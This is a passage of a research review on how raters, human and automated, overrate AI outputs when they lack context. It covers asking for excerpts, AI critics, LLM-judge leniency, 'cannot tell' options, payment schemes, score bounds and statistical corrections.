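A rater and a reviewer together were thus about as accurate as five raters who gave no excerpts. The excerpts also made mistakes easier to spot. One rater marked a page "Definitely Not Relevant" for someone who wanted to adopt a dog, but copied out a passage offering dogs for adoption. The reviewer noticed this and corrected the rating.

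McDonnell and colleagues suggest that inventing a plausible reason for a random verdict takes at least as much effort as doing the task properly. Workers who had completed 20 or more tasks took about as long with the excerpt as without it. The researchers had not screened workers in advance, so much of the improvement may have come from discouraging careless work. They also do not report whether the errors were too lenient or too harsh, so the gain in accuracy is not direct evidence that excerpts reduce positivity bias.

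Asking raters to explain their scores cannot give them missing information either. McDonnell's workers could read the whole page and a description of what the searcher wanted, but some raters in the second film-chat experiment could not see the user's reply. Although all raters in that experiment had to explain their scores, those who could not see the reply still gave higher usefulness scores than those who could.

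### Does an AI assistant find errors or add its own?

An AI assistant can point out faults that a rater would miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained language models at OpenAI to critique code written by other models. These critics caught more bugs than human contractors. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless", mostly in non-code tasks. This is evidence that some real training labels were too favourable, although the number of errors alone does not show how common they were.

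The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but made fewer false reports, so they did not simply repeat its reports.

In an ordinary rating task, it is harder to tell whether raters are using an assistant's advice or deferring to it. In *SODA-EVAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) asked five people to rate 100 responses from machine-written conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters then saw a list of any faults GPT-4 had found, but not its score, and could revise their own scores. Most revisions were downward. The average correlation between a rater's scores and the group's rose from 0.75 to 0.86, and the correlation with GPT-4's hidden scores from 0.73 to 0.82.

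The lower scores could mean that raters had been too generous before they saw the faults, or that they trusted GPT-4. A list of faults gives raters no reason to raise a score, so revisions would tend to be downward even if the original scores were fair. In a separate check, people considered GPT-4's findings correct about 86% of the time, so some of its criticism may have been mistaken. In one published example, a woman worries about finding another job that pays as much as her current one, then says her current job does not pay well. GPT-4 called this a contradiction, but a badly paid worker can still worry about earning even less.

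Mendonça and colleagues had no independent verdicts to tell these explanations apart. A follow-up could add invented faults to some of the lists. If raters lowered their scores as much for invented faults as for real ones, they would be deferring to the assistant rather than checking its claims.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors among them. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

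This looks like a favourable default among people who lacked the knowledge to judge, but the result for one table doesn't fit that explanation. The table's figure for BlackBerry was correct, though confirming it required knowing about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly, so most rejected it. People who approved whatever they could not judge would have approved this figure too. One table is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that raters without the necessary knowledge judge an answer by how it looks.

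The study also tested the effect of making rejection more work. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the other half and missed more errors, as we would expect if people avoid verdicts that take more effort. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The abstract emphasises the missed errors and omits the drop in wrong rejections. Evaluators who want reasons can ask for them with every verdict, as McDonnell and colleagues did, to avoid biasing the ratings.

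Participants with a more negative attitude to AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference, and it did not matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. This last result may not count against the idea that raters guess "good" because they expect most outputs to be good. Beck and colleagues do not report telling participants which of the early figures were wrong, so participants may never have learned that the supposed AI was unreliable.

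One kind of help is to have the assistant argue both sides. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered four difficult two-option questions and could question GPT-3.5, an older language model, before giving a final answer. Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both options. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three and wrong on one.

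People who read both arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for people who did not, but they did not improve significantly more on their initial guesses. Neither group did better than the model's 75%. The people who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities on average, partly because the other group deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right. Two-sided arguments may therefore be most useful when an evaluator cares more about finding failures than about the average verdict.

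### Replacing raters with language models

A language model that does not receive the user's request has no better basis for judging the output than a person who cannot see the request. For example, the reward models in the study by Wen and colleagues never received the passages they needed. But automated judges are often lenient even when they have the same material as human raters.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had four small open models judge whole passages for relevance to search queries. On a relevant-or-not scale, the models rated 19% to 45% of passages higher than people had, and 2% to 11% lower. On a four-point scale, they overrated 45% to 67% of passages and underrated 5% to 12%. Part of this imbalance may be due to the material, because a model can't overrate a passage that people gave the top grade.

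In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) had a small Llama model grade passages separately for exactness, coverage, topic and context, then combine these into a final grade from 0 to 3. The final grade differed from the human grade by at least two points for 1,009 of 4,412 passages, and the model was too lenient in 92.2% of these cases.

The model could have overrated 3,227 of the passages by two points, because people had graded them 0 or 1, and it did so for 29% of them. It could have underrated the other 1,185 by two points, but did so for only 7%. The model was therefore lenient, though less so than 92.2% suggests. Many of the overrated passages were about the right topic but left out important details the query asked for.

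Despite this leniency, the model's grades ranked the search systems almost the same as the human grades did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Farzi and Dietz explain that the model was about equally lenient towards every system. Its grades could still mislead an evaluator who wants to know how many answers are good, or who compares systems that differ in traits that raise the judge's grades. Yu and colleagues found that shortening a passage without changing its meaning tended to lower its grade, so a system that returned short answers could rank below one that returned longer versions of the same answers.

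Both results come from models with at most eight billion parameters, or in Farzi and Dietz's case from the smallest Llama model tested, so they are not estimates for today's leading models. Leniency already varied widely among the larger models of 2024. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) compared models on a set of passages, 33% of which human judges had marked relevant. With the same basic instructions, Command-R+ marked 84% relevant, GPT-4 53% and GPT-4o 32%.

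When the instructions also asked for an explanation, four of the five leading models labelled fewer passages "relevant" and became more accurate. GPT-4's share of "relevant" labels fell from 53% to 31%, and its accuracy rose from 73% to 78%. The fifth model, GPT-4o, had not been lenient before, and it marked slightly more passages relevant without becoming more accurate. Asking for reasons helped McDonnell's crowdworkers, and it seems to help some automated judges but not all.

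Automated judges can also be too harsh. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models checking code against its requirements reported faults in correct programs, and that more detailed instructions could make this worse. Replacing human raters with a model may therefore replace a positive bias with a negative one, depending on the task and the instructions.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine language models judge answers to 3,800 questions. Both could choose "Correct", "Incorrect" or, if they lacked the expertise to judge with confidence, "Abstain". The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as an individual physician did, with a kappa of 0.694 against 0.709.

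Four of the five models that judged answers they had written themselves rated those answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than models from other families did. A model that gets a question wrong may lack the knowledge to notice the mistake when judging the answer. But the gap could also reflect general leniency, because a model that rates all answers generously would rate its own highly too.

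Even with a reference answer, the physicians abstained more often on harder questions. Their median abstention rate was 2.68% for the easiest group and 13.74% for the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained in at most 0.51% of cases overall, and two of those (Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini) never abstained. The two models that abstained most, at 4.23% and 6.41%, agreed least with the physicians and abstained about as often on easy questions as on hard ones.

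A strong model that never abstains may be able to judge every answer. To find out, an evaluator would need to check whether its errors are concentrated in the cases where physicians abstained. The overall agreement figures don't show this because they combine easy and hard questions. An evaluator also can't safely substitute a model's confidence for abstention. In Yu and colleagues' relevant-or-not task, every model's average confidence was above 95% both when it agreed with the human label and when it disagreed.

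## How can evaluators record and correct for what raters cannot judge?

When Philipp and colleagues let physicians abstain, the physicians did so more often on harder questions, which showed the researchers where the experts could not judge. Most rating forms do not record this. An evaluator can record it by adding a "cannot tell" option, but must then decide how to pay raters for that answer and how to count it.

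### Does the option remove guesses or effort?

Survey researchers disagree about whether a "don't know" option keeps people who have no opinion from making one up, or lets people who have an opinion avoid the work of expressing it. *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) compared the two views using nine experiments in three household surveys. The option appealed most to the least educated respondents. According to *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality, which favours the second view.

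*Estimating public opinion from surveys* also reports a newer online experiment that asked 4,810 Americans eight political questions. Everyone could skip questions, but only half saw a "don't know" option. Those without it skipped 10 of 19,240 questions, while those with it declined to give an opinion 15% of the time. Letting people skip questions is therefore a poor substitute for showing them a "don't know" option.

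People who could decline to give an opinion but gave one anyway were more certain of it than people who had to choose, which suggests that the option removed some guesses. But the balance of opinion differed between the two groups by only about one percentage point on average, which could be chance. The difference was larger among people who knew little about politics, and on five of the eight questions, forcing them to choose moved their answers towards an even split, as random guessing would. Forcing people to choose therefore does not automatically produce favourable answers, at least when they are giving their own opinions.

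In a rating task, unlike an opinion survey, the evaluator can include a few outputs that anyone who reads the screen can judge. A rater who often answers "cannot tell" on these is probably avoiding work.

The option for raters who cannot judge also needs to be separate from the middle of the scale. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of automated judges, gave its human raters a correctness scale with a neutral score for cases where users may disagree and a separate "NA" for "not enough information". For completeness, however, the neutral score covers both an output with about half of the necessary information and one where it is unclear how much is necessary. An evaluator who averages the completeness scores will therefore treat some uncertain ratings as ratings of mediocre output.

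Raters can also disagree about what they are able to judge. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), two people classified language models' choices and stated reasons, and could mark either part as unclassifiable. They agreed about which parts were classifiable in 260 of 300 responses, but kappa was only 0.47, so one rater's "cannot tell" is weak evidence that nobody could tell.

### Asking first whether an output can be judged

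Evaluators can ask raters whether they are able to judge an output before asking for a verdict. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2021) used this two-step approach to check whether a given source supports everything in an output, which it calls "attribution to identified sources". Raters first saw the output and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and said whether they could understand all of the information. Only those who answered yes saw the source and judged whether it supported the output.

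In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out. If the system replies "the band was The Beatles", the rater cannot tell which band the reply means, and the task ends at the first step. Raters could also flag items they could not assess for other reasons, such as corrupted text or a source that required expert knowledge.

Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source from raters during the first step. People are used to filling gaps in conversation, so they may forgive an unclear output if they can work out its likely meaning from the source.

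This first step tests whether the output is clear, not whether the rater has enough information about the user. For the *Super* recommendation, an evaluator would need to ask a different question, such as "Can you tell from this screen what kind of film the user wanted?" Only raters who answered yes would then judge relevance.

Raters can also get the first step wrong, and a two-step form cannot help those who fill in missing information without noticing. Rashkin and colleagues compared their raters with two experts, both members of the research team, on 50 news summaries. Individual raters matched the experts on whether a summary was understandable only 60% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. In ambiguous cases, the experts tended to be critical, while the raters were lenient. One summary that only the raters accepted promises a lecturer's "expert advice" and claims that anyone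 can improve their "tasting skills", but never mentions what they would be tasting.

### Paying raters to admit that they cannot tell

Suppose a correct label earns a rater r, "cannot tell" earns s, and a wrong label earns nothing. A rater who thinks a label has probability p of being correct can expect to earn p × r by giving it. Answering therefore pays better than declining only if

p × r > s, or p > s/r

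If a correct answer pays 10 cents, a wrong answer pays nothing, and "cannot tell" pays 6 cents, the rater should answer only when more than 60% confident. If "cannot tell" also pays nothing, any guess is worth making. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (Ding and Zhou, 2016) therefore argues that clients must also pay for "unsure" answers.

Positivity bias makes s harder to set. A rater who believes that 80% of a chatbot's responses are good can expect to earn 8 cents by marking a response "good" without being able to judge it. To prevent that guess, "cannot tell" would have to pay more than 8 cents, but then a rater could earn over 80% of the full rate by choosing it for every response.

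Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, propose a scheme that pays much less to workers who decline every question. The client hides a few questions with known answers among the rest and bases payment on those. The client chooses a confidence threshold, T, below which workers should decline. Each correct answer to a hidden question multiplies the payment by 1/T, and declining one leaves the payment unchanged. One wrong answer to a hidden question reduces the payment to zero, or to any guaranteed minimum.

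With three hidden questions and a threshold of 50%, the payment might start at 10 cents and double with each correct answer, up to 80 cents. Answering a question multiplies a worker's expected payment by p/T, where p is the worker's confidence and T is the threshold, so answering is worthwhile only if p is above T. Shah and Zhou prove that no other scheme both rewards workers for answering only when their confidence is above T and pays the minimum to a worker who gets every attempted hidden question wrong. If a client added up separate payments for each question, with the same threshold and maximum, a worker who declined every question would get 40 cents instead of 10.

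When raters guess "good", the result depends on the threshold and on how many of the hidden outputs are good. The table applies the scheme to three hidden outputs, with a maximum of 80 cents.

| Rater's behaviour | Average pay, T = 50% | Average pay, T = 60% | Average pay, T = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines all three | 10 cents | 17 cents | 58 cents |
| Marks all three "good", when 80% of hidden outputs are good | 41 cents | 41 cents | 41 cents |
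| Marks all three "good", when half of hidden outputs are good | 10 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |

If 80% of the hidden outputs are good, thresholds of 50% and 60% both reward guessing favourably. A threshold of 90% discourages this, but a rater who declines to judge anything earns 58 cents. It is better to make half of the hidden outputs bad and tell raters so. A threshold of 60% is then enough to discourage favourable guesses, and a rater who declines to judge anything earns only 17 cents. But raters with weak evidence may become too suspicious of the real outputs, most of which may be good.

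Shah and Zhou tested their scheme in nine tasks on Mechanical Turk, such as identifying the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs. Workers who could decline made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than workers who had to answer everything. In the five multiple-choice tasks, majority votes among workers who could decline also usually had fewer errors, often half as many or fewer, at a similar or lower cost. The experiments changed the form and the payment together, so they do not show how much the payment contributed. None of the tasks involved rating AI output.

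The scheme requires questions with one correct answer and workers who know how confident they are. A lay rater who misses a medical error and feels sure of the answer will still mark it correct. The threat of losing everything could also make cautious raters decline outputs they can judge, because someone who is 90% sure of each of three answers has a 27% chance of getting at least one wrong.

Paying for "unsure" answers also uses up money that could buy labels. Ding and Zhou estimate that the cost of a reliable majority label is proportional to 1/(2μ − 1)² if everyone answers and has an average chance μ of being right. They estimate that it is proportional to 1/[(2T − 1)² × η] if the only people who answer are those whose chance of being right is at least T, and they make up a share η of the workforce.

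If the average worker is right 60% of the time, the relative cost is 25. If a fifth of workers are at least 90% accurate and only they answer, it falls to about 8. If only one worker in 25 is that accurate, it rises to 39. The "unsure" option therefore saves money when enough workers can judge the item and know that they can. If the evaluator has hidden the user's request from all workers, hiring more of them will mostly produce more "unsure" answers.

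### What to do with the answers

Suppose raters judge 49 of 100 outputs good and 21 bad, and cannot judge the other 30. The score depends heavily on how the evaluator counts those 30.

| Treatment of the 30 outputs | Score |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 49 of 70, or 70% |
| Count them all as bad | 49% |
| Count them all as good | 79% |
| Force a choice, with raters calling 90% of them good | 49 + 27 = 76% |

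If the raters' 70 verdicts are correct, the true score is between 49% and 79%, whatever the quality of the other 30 outputs. The gap between these bounds equals the share of outputs that raters could not judge. An evaluator can narrow the range by adding an assumption and stating it. For example, assuming that at least half of the 30 are good raises the lower bound to 64%.

Dropping the 30 gives the right score only if they are good as often as the other 70. This is often doubtful, and dropping them can distort a comparison even when it looks harmless. Rashkin and colleagues tested two versions of T5, a small language model, on 200 conversational questions, one with further training on the task and one without. They gave both versions the source text.

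| Model | Outputs raters could understand | Supported, as a share of understandable outputs | Understandable and supported, as a share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without further training | 43.0% | 82.6% | 35.5% |
| With further training | 99.0% | 87.9% | 87.0% |

The models are about five percentage points apart among the outputs that raters could understand (the second column), but more than 51 points apart among all outputs (the third). Rashkin and colleagues report the first two columns, so a reader can calculate the third, but someone who saw only the second would think the models were nearly equal. Counting an unintelligible answer as a failure is reasonable here because the model is at fault. It would be unfair if raters couldn't judge an output because the evaluator had hidden the user's request.

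Dropping the outputs that raters cannot judge can also reverse a ranking. Suppose raters can judge 90 of one chatbot's 100 answers and approve 63 of them, or 70%. They can judge only 50 of its rival's 100 answers, because the rest are too technical, and approve 40, or 80%. The rival leads if the evaluator drops the unjudged answers. But across all 100 answers, the first chatbot's true score could be from 63% to 73%, and the rival's from 40% to 90%, so the evaluator cannot tell from these ratings which is better.

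Combining several raters' answers can hide uncertainty again. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) used the two-step form with three raters per item. The researchers excluded an item if at least two raters flagged it. Otherwise, they labelled it "attributable" only if at least two raters said yes. One yes, one no and one flag therefore produced the same label as three noes. Publishing the separate counts would let readers see how often this happened and calculate their own bounds.

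### Planting outputs with known verdicts

Evaluators who already have forced-choice ratings cannot calculate these bounds, because they do not know which labels were guesses. They can still estimate how often raters guess favourably by planting outputs whose quality the evaluators already know.

To estimate both the share of outputs that raters can judge and the rate at which they approve the rest by default, evaluators need to plant good outputs as well as bad ones. With bad outputs alone, a 54% approval rate could mean that raters cannot judge any of them and approve 54% by default, or that they judge 40% correctly and approve 90% of the rest. If raters can judge the same share of good and bad outputs and have the same default rate for both, the share they can judge is the approval rate for good outputs minus the rate for bad ones, as in the calculation for GPT-3's medical answers. For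 example, if raters approve 94% of the good outputs and 54% of the bad ones, they can judge 40% of the outputs, and their default rate for the other 60% is 0.54/0.60, or 90%.

The two approval rates can also correct the score, even if the model of guessing is wrong:

true score = (observed score − approval of bad outputs) / (approval of good outputs − approval of bad outputs)

An observed score of 78% becomes (0.78 − 0.54)/0.40, or 60%. The correction is only as precise as the approval rates. With 100 planted bad outputs, the 54% approval rate for bad outputs could easily be wrong by ten percentage points, which would move the corrected score by about ten points. The correction becomes useless if raters approve good and bad outputs almost equally often, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

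The planted outputs must also be as hard to judge as the real ones. Many rating projects include questions with known answers. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) describes how task owners at Microsoft's search engine Bing can block workers who disagree too often with such answers. But a question that catches careless workers may be too easy to show how often raters guess favourably. A careful rater will reject a recipe offered as a film recommendation, but may approve a violent film recommended to a family if the rater can't see the family's request.

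A better planted item would be a plausible response that is wrong for a reason the raters cannot see. For example, the evaluator could take a recommendation from one conversation and put it in another where it does not fit the hidden request. People who can see the full conversation would have to confirm that the response is wrong, which adds to the cost.

### Showing some raters more context

An evaluator can estimate the bias by collecting better-informed ratings for a random sample of real outputs, without inventing bad ones. Suppose raters who cannot see the user's request mark 75% of 1,000 responses relevant. The evaluator picks 100 of the responses at random and has other raters judge them with the whole conversation. If the informed raters mark 15 fewer of these 100 relevant than the first raters did, the evaluator subtracts 15 percentage points from 75%, which gives a corrected score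 of about 60% for the full set.

The sample has to be random. If the evaluator provides full context only when raters disagree, the correction will miss any bad responses that uninformed raters unanimously approved. A cannot-tell option can make sampling more efficient by letting the evaluator draw only from the outputs that raters could not judge. In the example with 30 unjudged outputs, the evaluator could send a random ten to informed raters. If four were good, the evaluator would estimate that 12 of the 30 were good, for a score of 49 + 12 = 61%. A sample of ten would leave a wide margin of error.

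This method assumes that the informed labels are closer to the truth, which is a safer assumption for relevance than for usefulness. Each label also takes longer because raters have to read more. Each system and each question needs its own sample, because missing context can raise some scores and lower others, as it did in the second film-chat experiment.

Siro and colleagues measured positivity bias by varying the context that raters saw, which makes this the most directly tested approach. They did not use the resulting difference in ratings to correct the scores of competing systems, and their samples were too small for a precise correction.

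### Statistical models of lenient raters

Statistical models can adjust for raters who are more lenient or severe than their colleagues. Thomas and colleagues found that individual judges' baseline scores at Bing ranged from 7 to 79 on a 100-point scale. They recommend measuring these differences and considering whether to adjust for them.

They also found that judges' scores rose by about one point for each hour of work, while the judges spent less time on each label. They suggest that a tired judge may find it easier to assume a page is adequate than to check it, although a page layout that made high scores easier to click could also have contributed. The pattern reversed for people working late at night. Evaluators can keep such effects from favouring one system by mixing all the systems' outputs and collecting the ratings at the same time.

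Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply a method from educational testing called the many-facet Rasch model. It estimates an output's quality and a rater's severity together. If P is the probability of a particular score and P′ the probability of the score just below it, then

log(P/P′) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the output, δ is how demanding the criterion is, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ is how reluctant the rater is to move from the lower score to the higher one. Raters must judge some of the same outputs, because otherwise the model cannot separate a rater's severity from the quality of the outputs they received.

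Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed 6,312 ratings from OpenAI's research on news summaries. Fifteen raters had used seven-point scales to score summaries from 19 sources, including several language models and human writers. T5 had the highest raw average score of any model. After Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish adjusted for rater severity, two models trained on human feedback ranked above T5 and the human-written summaries. One of those two models had received many of its ratings from unusually severe raters.

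The new ranking may be fairer, but the study has no independent judgment to confirm this. The researchers had to fit the model separately for each source because a version that included all of them did not work, so comparing the sources depends on the separate scales being comparable. They call the analysis a proof of concept.

Evaluators can use the equation to tell whether one rater is harsher than another, but not to detect a positivity bias that all raters share. This is because adding one to every output's quality and one to every rater's severity leaves θ − ρ unchanged. If every rater approves most responses when the request is hidden, their shared leniency will appear in the model as higher quality. Evaluators can't detect this by subtracting each rater's average score either.

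Ratings from informed people can supply the missing reference point. If some responses are rated both with and without the request, the evaluator can add a term to the equation:

log(P/P′) = θ − δ − ρ − τ + β × h

where h is 1 if the request was hidden and 0 if the rater saw it. A positive β means that hiding the request made higher scores more likely, after allowing for differences between individual raters. This version still assumes that missing context affects every output equally, which the film-chat results make doubtful. An evaluator could estimate a separate β for each system and each question, but would need many more ratings. The labels that Siro and colleagues published for each context condition could provide a first test, if the files identify which rater gave each one.
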